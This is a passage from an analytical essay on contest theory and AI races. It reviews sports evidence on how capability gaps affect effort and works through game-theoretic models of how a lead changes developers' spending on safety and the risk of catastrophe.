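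Woods chose his tournaments, and he may have preferred those with difficult courses. In *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017) found that, before any adjustment, the top-ranked golfers needed 6 more strokes over a tournament when Woods played. After they adjusted for the course, the weather and the other entrants, the difference fell to about 1 stroke. The table gives the extra strokes that Brown estimated and those that Babington and colleagues found in their largest sample.

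| Golfers' ranking | First round, Brown | First round, Babington and colleagues | Whole tournament, Brown | Whole tournament, Babington and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| 21 to 200 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Lower | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.60 | −0.06 |

Connolly and Rendleman doubted the size of the effect before Brown's article appeared. In *Dominance, Intimidation, and 'Choking' on the PGA Tour* (2008), they estimated it at 0.051 strokes, compared with 0.2 strokes per round in Brown's work. In their 2014 reanalysis, Brown's result weakened when they added tournaments she had left out, and again when they allowed for conditions that affect everyone in a tournament. For example, difficult hole positions raise all the scores that week, so a hundred bad scores may have the same cause.

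With that allowance, the estimate for the top 20 over a whole tournament is 1.09 strokes, with a standard error of about 1. This is consistent both with no effect and with an effect as large as Brown's. The first-round estimate is 0.68 with a standard error of 0.35, which makes it borderline statistically significant. Babington and colleagues conclude that there is little robust evidence of a superstar effect, but this does not show that there is none.

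They also looked for the effect with three other stars, the golfer Annika Sörenstam and the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. Sörenstam was at least as dominant as Woods, yet her highest-ranked rivals scored about half a stroke better over a tournament when she played, a difference well within the margin of error. The top skiers showed no reliable change either. Lower-ranked men finished downhill races more often when Maier took part, which may mean they skied more cautiously.

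Under the raffle rule with a single prize, a star should also discourage each opponent more in a large field than in a two-player contest. Suppose 144 equally good golfers compete and one becomes twice as effective. That golfer's chance of winning rises to about 50 percent, and everyone else's effort falls by half. Between two rivals, the same advantage lowers effort by only 11 percent. Golf's large fields should therefore make discouragement easier to find, but its tournaments award many prizes. About half the entrants win money, and second place pays 60 percent as much as first, so golfers with no hope of beating Woods still had substantial prize money to compete for.

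These studies leave out the star's own scores. They can show whether the others lose heart, but not whether the leader relaxes.

### Darts and chess, where both sides are visible

Darts comes closer to a test of two unequal rivals. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, Brox and Goller (2024) studied 4,776 professional matches from 2010 to 2020. Organisers give the highest-ranked players fixed places in the schedule and draw lower-ranked opponents for them at random, so chance largely decides how unequal a match will be. Neither player can interfere with the other's throws.

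The weaker player threw worse as the gap in ability widened, even when the gap was only moderate. The stronger player threw slightly better, especially in the first half of the match. Favourites therefore won more often than the difference in ability alone would explain.

Kirkegaard's theory predicts that a contestant of given ability works hardest when the odds are even. If performance is a good guide to effort, the weaker players fit this prediction but the stronger ones do not. Brox and Goller suggest that it may not be a good guide, because a favourite in a close match feels more pressure and may throw badly despite trying hard. They also suggest that favourites dread the regret of losing to a much weaker opponent, and so play better against one. Only the second explanation requires the favourite's effort to rise with the gap in ability.

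They also found that favourites did worse when their likely opponent in the next round was stronger, which looks more like a response to incentives. Winning a match is worth less to someone who expects to lose the next one, so they have less reason to try. Underdogs showed no such response. The value of taking the lead in AI also depends on whether a developer could keep it.

Chance also decides who gets the advantage of throwing first. When the weaker player got it, that player did better and the favourite did no worse, and the benefit was larger in more unequal matches. Brox and Goller also describe an auction experiment by Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech that had a different result. Favouring the weaker bidders encouraged them, but the stronger ones bid less aggressively, which cancelled the gain. The two results need not conflict, because the auction measured how much people were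 willing to spend and the darts data measured how well players threw.

Computers can grade every move in a chess game. In *The Queen's Gambit*, Bilen and Matros (2023) analysed more than 2 million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019, treating Bobby Fischer, Anatoly Karpov, Garry Kasparov, Magnus Carlsen and Hou Yifan as the stars. They measured how far each move fell short of the best one available. Strong players create difficult positions, in which anyone would make more mistakes, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate each position's complexity and compared games of similar complexity.

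Players made more mistakes than expected when they faced a star. The star's presence also changed how the others played against one another at the same tournament. When the star was only slightly stronger, they played better, and those ranked just below the star improved most. When the star was much stronger, the top players among them made more mistakes and lost more often.

This pattern resembles the standard result, because people with a realistic chance of first place seem to play better, while those without one do not. But mistakes are not the same as effort, and the researchers attribute the poor play against stars to intimidation and choking. The stars were also not randomly assigned to tournaments, since these events were by invitation.

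### Rivals who spur each other on

Studies of swimming and running have found the opposite effect. Bilen and Matros report that Yamane and Hayashi compared swimmers in neighbouring lanes and found that a fast neighbour improved a swimmer's performance. The effect appeared in freestyle, where swimmers can easily see the next lane, but not in backstroke, where they can't. Drugov and Ryvkin list two studies by Hill, one of sprinting and one of track and field, that also found positive effects of strong rivals.

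The odds of winning do not easily explain these results, since a swimmer's odds are much the same whether a fast rival is in the next lane or three lanes away. Seeing a rival probably helps people to set their pace or makes them push harder. For this reason, Babington and colleagues avoided sports in which rivals race side by side. The swimming and running studies are weak evidence against the standard result because they measure performance, not effort, and do not assign rivals at random. They do suggest that a visible rival can have effects that contest models leave out. Such effects may matter for AI developers, who watch one another's releases closely.

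### Programmers, designers and sales staff

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) studied programming contests, a setting closer to the work of AI developers. According to Bilen and Matros's summary, lower-ability programmers responded badly to more competition and higher-ability ones responded well. Contestants were in effect sorted at random, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than those in golf or chess. But the study examined the effect of adding competitors, not of widening the ability gap between them, and it again measured performance rather than effort.

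Gross (2020) found that creative output in commercial logo design contests peaked at a moderate level of competition. Designers could see from interim ratings how they stood. Some competition encouraged them to try new ideas, but very intense competition made them less creative. If research works the same way, a close race could bring more hours of work but less originality, so total effort would overstate progress.

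How a firm pays its staff can also change the effect of unequal ability. Brox and Goller cite a study of sales departments by Chan, Li and Pierce, who found that differences in ability lowered a firm's sales performance when staff earned individual rewards and raised it when they earned team rewards. Good sellers have more reason to help weaker colleagues when they share rewards than when they compete for them. AI developers do not share a pay scheme, but some share investors, suppliers or published research, which could weaken the discouraging effect of a lead.

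### From these contests to AI developers

The strongest evidence that more even odds raise effort comes from the laboratory, where researchers can observe effort directly. The most consistent finding from field studies is that weaker contestants in direct competition did worse against much stronger opponents, in both darts and chess. The evidence that leaders relax is much weaker. The stronger students in Bull, Schotter and Weigelt's experiment worked harder than predicted, and favourites at darts played slightly better as their advantage grew.

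For AI, this makes the follower's response easier to predict than the leader's. A developer far behind may well reduce its effort, but total effort could change little if the leader, which has the larger budget, carries on as before. Athletes are a poor guide to how large these changes would be, because a golfer can only practise more or concentrate harder, whereas a developer can raise money and multiply its spending within a year.

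The studies also treat effort as a single quantity. Darts players, for example, don't divide resources between performance and safety, so the results cannot show whether an AI developer under pressure would take resources from safety testing or find them elsewhere.

Developers would be easier to study than athletes in one respect, because spending on staff and computing power leaves records. A researcher could compare those records with the gap between the leading models over time. It would be hard to tell cause from effect, however, because heavy spending by a developer also changes the gap, so high spending in a close race might be the reason the race is close.

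## How a capability gap changes safety when safety slows a developer down

A close race could make developers put more into capability without making them less careful. Safety suffers only if the extra capability work uses resources that would otherwise go to safety.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and spends 90 on capability and 10 on safety. A rival catches up, and the developer moves 5 units from safety to capability. Capability work grows by about 6 percent, but safety work halves. If investors supply another 5 units instead, capability work grows by the same amount and the developer still spends 10 units on safety.

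### Which resources are limited

Most models of risky races assume a fixed budget. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They argue that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much, but acknowledge that a state free to choose its budget might prefer to stay out of the race, as most states have done with nuclear weapons.

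The leading AI developers' budgets are growing quickly. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is roughly tripling each year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that it had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion of it left. A developer whose compute quadruples in a year could halve the share it gives to safety and still double the amount of compute used for safety.

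Chips are harder to get at short notice than money. A developer can buy more over a year or two, but until then a chip running a safety experiment can't also be training a new model. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, ran into this limit. In 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it then had. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen sources, reported that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later found that the team received only 1 or 2 percent, according to Tech Brew. Safety work clearly lost out to other uses of the chips, but the reports do not show that it would have received more if OpenAI's rivals had been further behind.

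Investors can do even less about time, because a test that needs a finished model delays the model's release, however rich the developer is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on insuring AI companies, points to a growing number of reports that leading firms rush their tests for dangerous capabilities. It also explains why competition can improve safety. Much safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want a model that makes costly mistakes, so firms competing for them have reason to do it. Research on rare catastrophes brings in few customers, and the paper argues that firms neglect it.

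### How much safety costs a developer

Developers have recently begun to publish figures on how they use compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate it. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* that safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026.

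If Anthropic had dropped all this safety work, its other research would have had about 6 percent more compute. If progress sped up in proportion, a year's work would take about three weeks less. This is a small gain for giving up a whole safety programme, so developers in a close race are probably more tempted to cut safety somewhere other than research compute. However, the 6 percent figure covers one week at one company and leaves out staff and delayed releases.

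Other safety measures slow a developer down more. In *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and introduced this monitoring. If that overhead applied to everything a fixed stock of chips did, the chips would do about 17 percent less other work. OpenAI accepted the overhead while competing with several strong rivals, so a close race does not rule out safety measures that slow a developer down substantially.

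A developer can also take compute for safety from its customers rather than from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources. Taking compute from research delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking it from customers does not delay them. In the paper's baseline, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Using customers' compute for safety early on cuts that to 51 percent, which is within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cut capability research. But in the model, a regulator chooses the allocation. A developer that needs revenue to stay in the race may be no more willing to turn customers away than to slow its research.

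### When extra resources reduce the danger

A larger budget does not necessarily make a race safer, even when capability and safety compete for the same budget. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on how many firms are racing. Each firm expects to benefit from reaching AGI as long as the number of firms does not exceed a critical level. With more firms than that, each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good but races anyway.

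Racing can still be rational in that second situation, because a firm that drops out gains little protection. It would still suffer from a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. This fits the critical number of firms, at which extra resources switch from lowering risk to raising it. A firm that values the outcome has a reason to spend part of a larger budget on protecting it, and that reason is weaker for a firm that races only because the others do.

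More investment might therefore improve safety when two developers are closely matched, but the same investment might reduce it in a crowded industry. These results come from varying the number of firms and their resources, without comparing evenly matched firms with unequal ones, so they don't show how a capability gap would affect safety.

### A race in which the higher score always wins

The effect of a gap is clearer in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

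Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − d, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)·s, where e is enmity. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

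(1 − e)·s ≥ s − d, which is the same as s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 when enmity is 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. If enmity is above zero, the winner takes no precautions at parity and a disaster is certain. The risk then falls linearly as the lead grows, reaching zero when the lead equals the enmity. Danger peaks as sharply at parity as effort does in an all-pay auction.

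The follower, however, behaves differently from a weaker bidder in an all-pay auction, which often gives up because it would have to pay for its effort even if it lost. A follower that cuts safety and loses never deploys its unsafe system, so the cut does it no harm. At an enmity of 1, the follower drops safety altogether. The race is closer to an ordinary auction, in which only the winner pays, and cutting safety is not effort in the sense that contest theory uses. The follower puts the most pressure on the leader when it is close behind, even though it never wins.

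Armstrong and colleagues also find that adding teams makes this kind of race more dangerous. In their model, the winner's safety depends only on the gap between the top two teams, and that gap tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five shrinks the average gap from one third to one sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

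### Adding luck to the race

In a real race, a team with a slightly lower score would sometimes win. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the scores but add luck, with a formula that also describes a tournament with Gumbel luck:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(d − s₁ + s₂)))

Here p₁ is the leader's chance of winning, s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' safety levels, and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each side is equally likely to win. As m grows, the race approaches the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

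Take an enmity of 1. The leader then cares only about winning safely, so its expected gain is s₁·p₁. Suppose it considers a small increase in safety. The extra safety is worth something only if it wins, so the benefit per unit is p₁. The cost is a lower chance of winning. Each unit of safety reduces that chance by m·p₁·p₂, where p₂ is the follower's chance, and a win is worth s₁. The leader stops where the benefit equals the cost:

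p₁ = s₁·m·p₁·p₂, which gives s₁ = 1/(m·p₂).

The same reasoning gives s₂ = 1/(m·p₁) for the follower. If the formula gives more than 1, the side chooses 1.

A side's safety therefore depends on how likely its rival is to win. The follower loses little by cutting safety, because it will probably never use its system, while the leader will probably win and so has more to lose. As the gap widens, the leader becomes more careful and the follower less so. If either side cuts safety for some other reason, its chance of winning rises, and the other side responds by cutting too.

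The harm depends on the winner's safety, which on average is

p₁·s₁ + p₂·s₂ = (1/m)·(p₁/p₂ + p₂/p₁).

The second bracket contains a number plus its reciprocal, as in Drugov and Ryvkin's tournament. This sum is smallest, at 2, when the odds are even. As long as both sides choose less than full safety, the winner's expected safety is lowest at parity, where it is 2/m.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium in fixed choices, but no simple formula gives safety directly from the gap. It is easy to work backwards, though. Any odds give the two safety levels, and the gap that produces those odds is then

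d = s₁ − s₂ + ln(p₁/p₂)/m.

### A worked example

Let m be 4 and enmity be 1. If both sides were equally capable and chose full safety, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one side cut its safety to 0.8, it would win 69 percent of the time and raise its expected payoff to 0.55, so full safety is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and have an expected payoff of only 0.25, so both would be better off if they could agree on full safety.

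The table shows how safety changes as a capability gap opens. The last column gives the winner's safety at each gap if luck played no part.

| Capability gap | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner's expected safety | Winner's safety without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 0.69 | 70% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
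| 0.94 | 75% | 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1.03 | 80% | 1 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 1.27 | 90% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1 |

At a gap of 1.03, the chance of disaster is 14 percent, compared with 50 percent at parity. The leader now takes every precaution, so all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the follower wins. The follower is less safe than at parity (0.31 instead of 0.50), but it wins only a fifth of the time.

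When luck helps decide the winner, a small capability gap hardly improves safety. With a gap of 0.1, the winner's expected safety is about 0.504. Danger peaks at parity but falls slowly as a gap opens, as effort does in a raffle. Without luck, a gap of 0.1 would raise the winner's safety from 0 to 0.1. Luck also makes close races safer and lopsided ones more dangerous, much as it reduces effort in close tournaments and increases it in lopsided ones.

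Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in their own simulations. They fix one state's capability at 0.5 and vary the other's between 0 and 1. When the states know each other's capabilities, the race is most dangerous if both are at 0.5. With enmity at 1 and m = 8, the rule above gives an expected safety of 0.25 when capabilities are equal and 0.44 when the gap is 0.5. With m = 5, the figures are 0.40 and 0.53.

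### When a lead is more dangerous than parity

The result changes if luck matters more. At m = 2, two level rivals both choose full safety, so no disaster can happen. If one leads by 0.73 in capability, the leader still chooses full safety, but the follower cuts its safety from 1 to 0.71. Since the follower wins 29 percent of the time, the chance of disaster rises to about 9 percent. The follower accepts this risk because it has less to lose from an unsafe victory than a level rival does, and it has a gap to make up.

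With enmity at 1, three ranges of decisiveness follow from the rule:

- If m is 1 or less, both sides choose full safety at any gap.
- If m is between 1 and 2.25, some gap is more dangerous than parity, though the risk at the worst gap never exceeds about 11 percent.
- If m is above 2.25, parity is the most dangerous state.

So the claim that parity is most dangerous holds where the danger is large, and fails only in races that are fairly safe anyway.

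It is hard to say where AI development falls in these ranges, but m can be translated into chances of winning. If one of two level rivals abandoned safety completely while the other took every precaution, the first would win 88 percent of the time at m = 2 and 98 percent at m = 4. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues say that level rivals avoid a race to the bottom when the path of development is "even moderately uncertain". At m = 2, abandoning safety would raise a rival's chance of winning from 50 to 88 percent, but level rivals still avoid the race to the bottom entirely because the victory would end in disaster.

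According to the same summary, leading AI labs publish results about their capabilities and still invest in safety, which contradicts the prediction of zero safety between evenly matched rivals. Possible explanations include luck, low enmity, laws, reputation and the wish to sell a reliable product.

Decisiveness may also rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress well, and they later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of rising decisiveness reducing safety. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised the stakes, and further calculations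 had suggested that igniting the atmosphere was improbable.

### How long a lead has to be

In these models, a gap of 1 is a lead as large as the progress a developer would lose by moving from no safety to full safety. Its length in months depends on how much full safety would delay the developer.

Suppose a one-month lead in performance gives a developer 58:42 odds of winning, and enmity is 1. The table shows the winner's expected safety for three possible delays.

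| Delay caused by full safety | Decisiveness (m) | Winner's expected safety at parity | Winner's expected safety with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 12 months | 4 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 24 months | 8 | 0.25 | 0.44 |

A longer delay raises m because abandoning safety then saves more time. A 12-month lead removes most of the danger when full safety takes 12 months. If full safety takes 24 months, a leader with the same lead still cuts many corners, and the winner is less safe than a developer level with its rival would be if full safety took 12 months. Halving the delay from 12 months to 6 improves safety more than a 12-month lead does. Anyone who argues that a particular lead would make developers careful therefore has to say how long full safety takes.

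These figures are based on the assumption that each step towards full safety causes the same delay, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. If the first precautions cause little delay and only the last ones cause long delays, developers in a close race would have less reason to drop the first ones. Developers in the models also know how much each precaution helps, which is doubtful for AI systems more capable than any that exist.

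### How enmity changes the danger

When enmity is below 1, each side gains something from a safe victory by its rival. The rule becomes

s₁ = (1 − e)·s₂ + 1/(m·p₂),

and similarly for the follower. The winner's expected safety is again lowest at parity if both choose less than full safety, but its level there is 2/(m·e), so it rises as enmity falls. At m = 4, level rivals choose 0.50 at an enmity of 1, 0.67 at 0.75 and full safety at 0.5. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.75 improves safety at parity about as much as a gap of 0.64 would with enmity at 1.

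Enmity can be high because two rivals are hostile, or because the winner could do a great deal with the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. Two American AI companies might be less alarmed by each other's success than the United States and China would be, and so choose more safety at the same capability gap. But enmity between the companies could be high even without hostility if each thought that losing would ruin it.

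### When developers don't know how close they are

Parity can make developers reckless only if they know about it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows its own capability but not its rival's bases its safety level only on its own capability. With two teams and an enmity of 1, it sets its safety level at half its capability, up to full safety.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1 and both developers know each other's capability. The leader's safety is 0.1 if its rival's capability is 0.9, and 0.9 if its rival's capability is 0.1. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses 0.5 in both cases, so the gap no longer affects the winner's safety. Keeping capabilities private therefore makes the close race safer and the lopsided race more dangerous.

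Which arrangement is safer overall depends on how often close races occur. If capabilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 33 percent when they are private. If the range is 0 to 4, so that capability matters more relative to cutting corners, the chances are 23 and 8 percent. A private race is dangerous only if both teams have low capability, which is rare when the range is wide, while a public race is dangerous whenever the teams are close, which is more common. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, even their own, and in both examples they choose full safety.

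Whether known or private capabilities are more dangerous can depend on how much luck matters. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that known capabilities are more dangerous only when m is above about 6. When m is lower and luck matters more, close rivals that know they are close no longer cut safety so sharply. Weak rivals with private information still take risks, because they believe they are probably behind. Parity can therefore be the most dangerous state among rivals who know their positions, while that knowledge still makes races safer on average.

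Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two cases with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed a close rival, and the United States gave its own satellite programme higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. Information about missiles was private, and American estimates wrongly put the Soviet Union far ahead. The United States built quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Rivals sped up in these examples both when they were close and when one believed it was far behind. The examples provide little evidence about safety, because a larger arsenal or an earlier launch does not show how many precautions anyone dropped.

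AI developers fall between the two cases. Each can test its rivals' released models, but a rival may have a better unreleased one. A developer that wrongly believes a rival has caught up would cut safety as if the race were close, however large its real lead.

### A model with the opposite result

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. They find that if the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology until it catches up. If the states are highly hostile, the follower may use it sooner. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of the paper, which they say found that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

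At high enmity, that is the opposite of the worked example, in which a gap of 1.03 reduced the chance of disaster from 50 to 14 percent. In that example, the follower's lower safety mattered only when it won, which happened a fifth of the time. A follower that can deploy a dangerous system without winning could also cause harm when it loses.

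## How the answer depends on whose safety failure causes harm

In the worked example, the follower's neglect of safety does harm only if the follower wins. Other models of AI races make different assumptions about whose failure matters. There are three main rules:

- Winner only: a disaster can come only from the system that wins the race.
- Every developer: any developer's system can fail, whoever wins, and each fails or not independently of the others.
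- Least safe: the developer with the lowest safety decides whether there is a disaster.

Suppose two developers each choose a safety level of 0.5. If their systems fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one fails is 75 percent. But if both systems depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a method they share can be controlled, either both fail or neither does. The chance is then 50 percent, and it does not fall if one developer is more careful than the other.

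The table applies each rule to the choices from the worked example, where decisiveness (m) is 4 and enmity is 1.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Disaster, winner only | Disaster, every developer | Disaster, least safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 46% | 74% | 58% |
| 0.94 | 1 | 0.33 | 17% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.03 | 1 | 0.31 | 14% | 69% | 69% |
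| 1.27 | 1 | 0.28 | 7% | 72% | 72% |

A gap of 1.03 makes the race much safer if only the winner's safety matters. If the least safe developer determines the outcome, the same gap raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 69 percent. If every developer's system can cause harm, the gap makes little difference, because the leader's caution removes the risk from its own system but not from the follower's.

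### How the rule changes the developers' choices

The table holds the developers' choices fixed, but they made those choices knowing that a loser's safety failure would do no harm. A different rule about whose failure causes harm can change their incentives.

If any developer's system can cause a disaster, not just the winner's, and enmity is 1, developers make the same choices as under the winner-only rule. Each developer then cares only about winning without a disaster, and the rival's risk reduces the chance of that by the same proportion whatever the developer does. At an enmity of 0.75, evenly matched rivals raise their safety from 0.67 to 0.83, because a developer's own failure would now also destroy what it stands to gain from a rival's safe victory. The chance of disaster is 31 percent, slightly less than the 33 percent under the winner-only rule, even though either system can now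 cause one.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares the two rules in a contest where developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Under either rule, a large enough cost advantage for one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, although a small advantage can raise it. With a large advantage, the leader can shift from performance to safety because its rivals can hardly compete.

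This result holds only if a disaster is worse for each developer than losing. A follower with almost no chance of winning then has little to gain from neglecting safety, and a disaster would leave it worse off than defeat. In the worked example, the follower considers a disaster no worse than defeat, so its safety keeps falling as the gap widens.

When a safety failure at any developer can harm everyone, a careful leader acting alone can reduce the risk only to a limited extent. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of three identical labs ruins them all. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

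### When the least safe developer decides

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) combines a Tullock contest with a catastrophe that strikes everyone. Each player chooses how much freedom, x, to give its technology, such as how much an AI system may do on its own. More freedom makes the technology more competitive, but beyond some unknown level it sets off the catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is therefore F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level any player chooses.

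If there is no catastrophe, player i wins with probability p_i, given by the Tullock formula with decisiveness r. Winning is worth π_i, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs every player 1. The expected payoff is

U_i = (1 − F(x_max))·p_i·π_i − F(x_max).

Suppose one player is stricter than the other. The risk depends only on the looser player's choice, so the stricter player's extra restraint protects nobody. The stricter player can improve its odds of winning at no extra risk by loosening its restrictions, so it does until they match its rival's. In any equilibrium with fixed choices, all players therefore choose the same level of restriction, however differently they value winning.

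To find that level, start with two players at the same x and let one loosen slightly. As in any Tullock contest at even odds, its chance of winning rises at a rate of r/(4x). The probability of catastrophe rises at a rate of F′, and a catastrophe would cost the player 1 plus the π/2 it expected to win. It stays put if

(1 − F)·π·r/(4x) ≤ F′·(1 + π/2).

Dividing both sides by π leaves F′·(1/π + ½) on the right, which is smaller for a player who values winning more. The player with the highest π is therefore the first to find loosening worthwhile, and the other then follows. Only the highest π matters, because if the player who has it is content with the common level, so is everyone else.

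If the risk rises in proportion to x, then F′ = F/x, and the safest equilibrium has

F = rπ / (rπ + 4 + 2π).

Suppose winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, so that π is 0.1. The chance of catastrophe is then 2.3 percent at r = 1, 6.7 percent at r = 3 and 41.7 percent at r = 30. Rivals who fear a catastrophe far more than defeat can still run a large risk of one if a small advantage nearly decides the contest. If the contest is decisive enough, the only equilibrium is for rivals to drop all restraint.

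These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Dropping all restraint is always an equilibrium too, since a player who holds back alone loses ground without preventing a catastrophe. Polborn follows the economist Jack Hirshleifer in expecting players to settle on the safest equilibrium, which is the only one left if they move in turn. Adding players lowers the danger when π is at most 1, because a small loosening of restraint is then less likely to decide the winner. With five players and r = 30, the chance of catastrophe is 32 percent.

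### Unequal motivation and unequal capability

In this contest, the risk of catastrophe does not fall when the players differ in how much they want to win. With r = 30, the chance of catastrophe is 41.7 percent when both players value winning at 0.1, and it stays at 41.7 percent if one player's value drops to 0.05. If the values are 0.15 and 0.05, which also average 0.1, the chance rises to 51 percent.

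In a raffle, a contestant who cares less about the prize saves money by buying fewer tickets. In Polborn's model, players spend nothing to loosen restrictions, so even a player who barely wants to win has no reason to stay stricter than its rival. If they had to spend something, players who cared much less about winning might hold back, but the danger would still depend on whichever player's restrictions were loosest.

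Polborn's players differ only in motivation, but the same steps work when players differ in capability. Suppose one side's technology is four times as effective as the other's at any x, so the odds are 80:20 when both choose the same x. The table shows the chance of catastrophe for r = 1.

| Value of winning (π) | Parity | Odds of 80:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
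| 10 | 29.4% | 34.8% |

Lopsided odds make extra freedom less useful to both sides, just as they reduce the return on effort in a raffle. But they also make the weaker side more reckless, because it expects little from a safe outcome and so has less to lose. The first effect matters more when a catastrophe is much worse than defeat, so a gap between the sides reduces the danger. When a catastrophe is hardly worse than defeat, the second effect matters more and a gap increases the danger.

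The worked example is of the latter kind. If the chance of disaster depended only on the least safe developer, the leader would gain nothing by choosing full safety while the follower chose 0.31. The leader would drop to 0.31 too, and the follower would then cut its own safety further. In the safest equilibrium, both choose about 0.25, so the gap of 1.03 raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. The earlier table understates the harm, at 69 percent, because it holds the developers' choices fixed.

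A gap between rivals reduces the danger more clearly if only the most advanced technology can cause harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm has a strong reason to continue when its rival is level, because a little more progress wins a larger share of the market. If the rival is far behind, the firm already has most of the market and so has less reason to continue. In one example, two level firms can continue until the cumulative chance of disaster is 78 percent, while a firm whose rival never got started would stop at 44 percent. The follower's haste does not matter here unless the follower takes the lead.

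### Racing or pausing

Governments may have to choose whether to race at all, rather than how much safety to adopt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race to build superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses and still wins causes none, so the harm depends on the winner's choice.

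The formula for the odds is the same as in the worked example, with m written as 1/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Racing while a rival pauses improves the odds as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe brings a loss of C. W is the same as enmity, but C can make a catastrophe much worse than losing.

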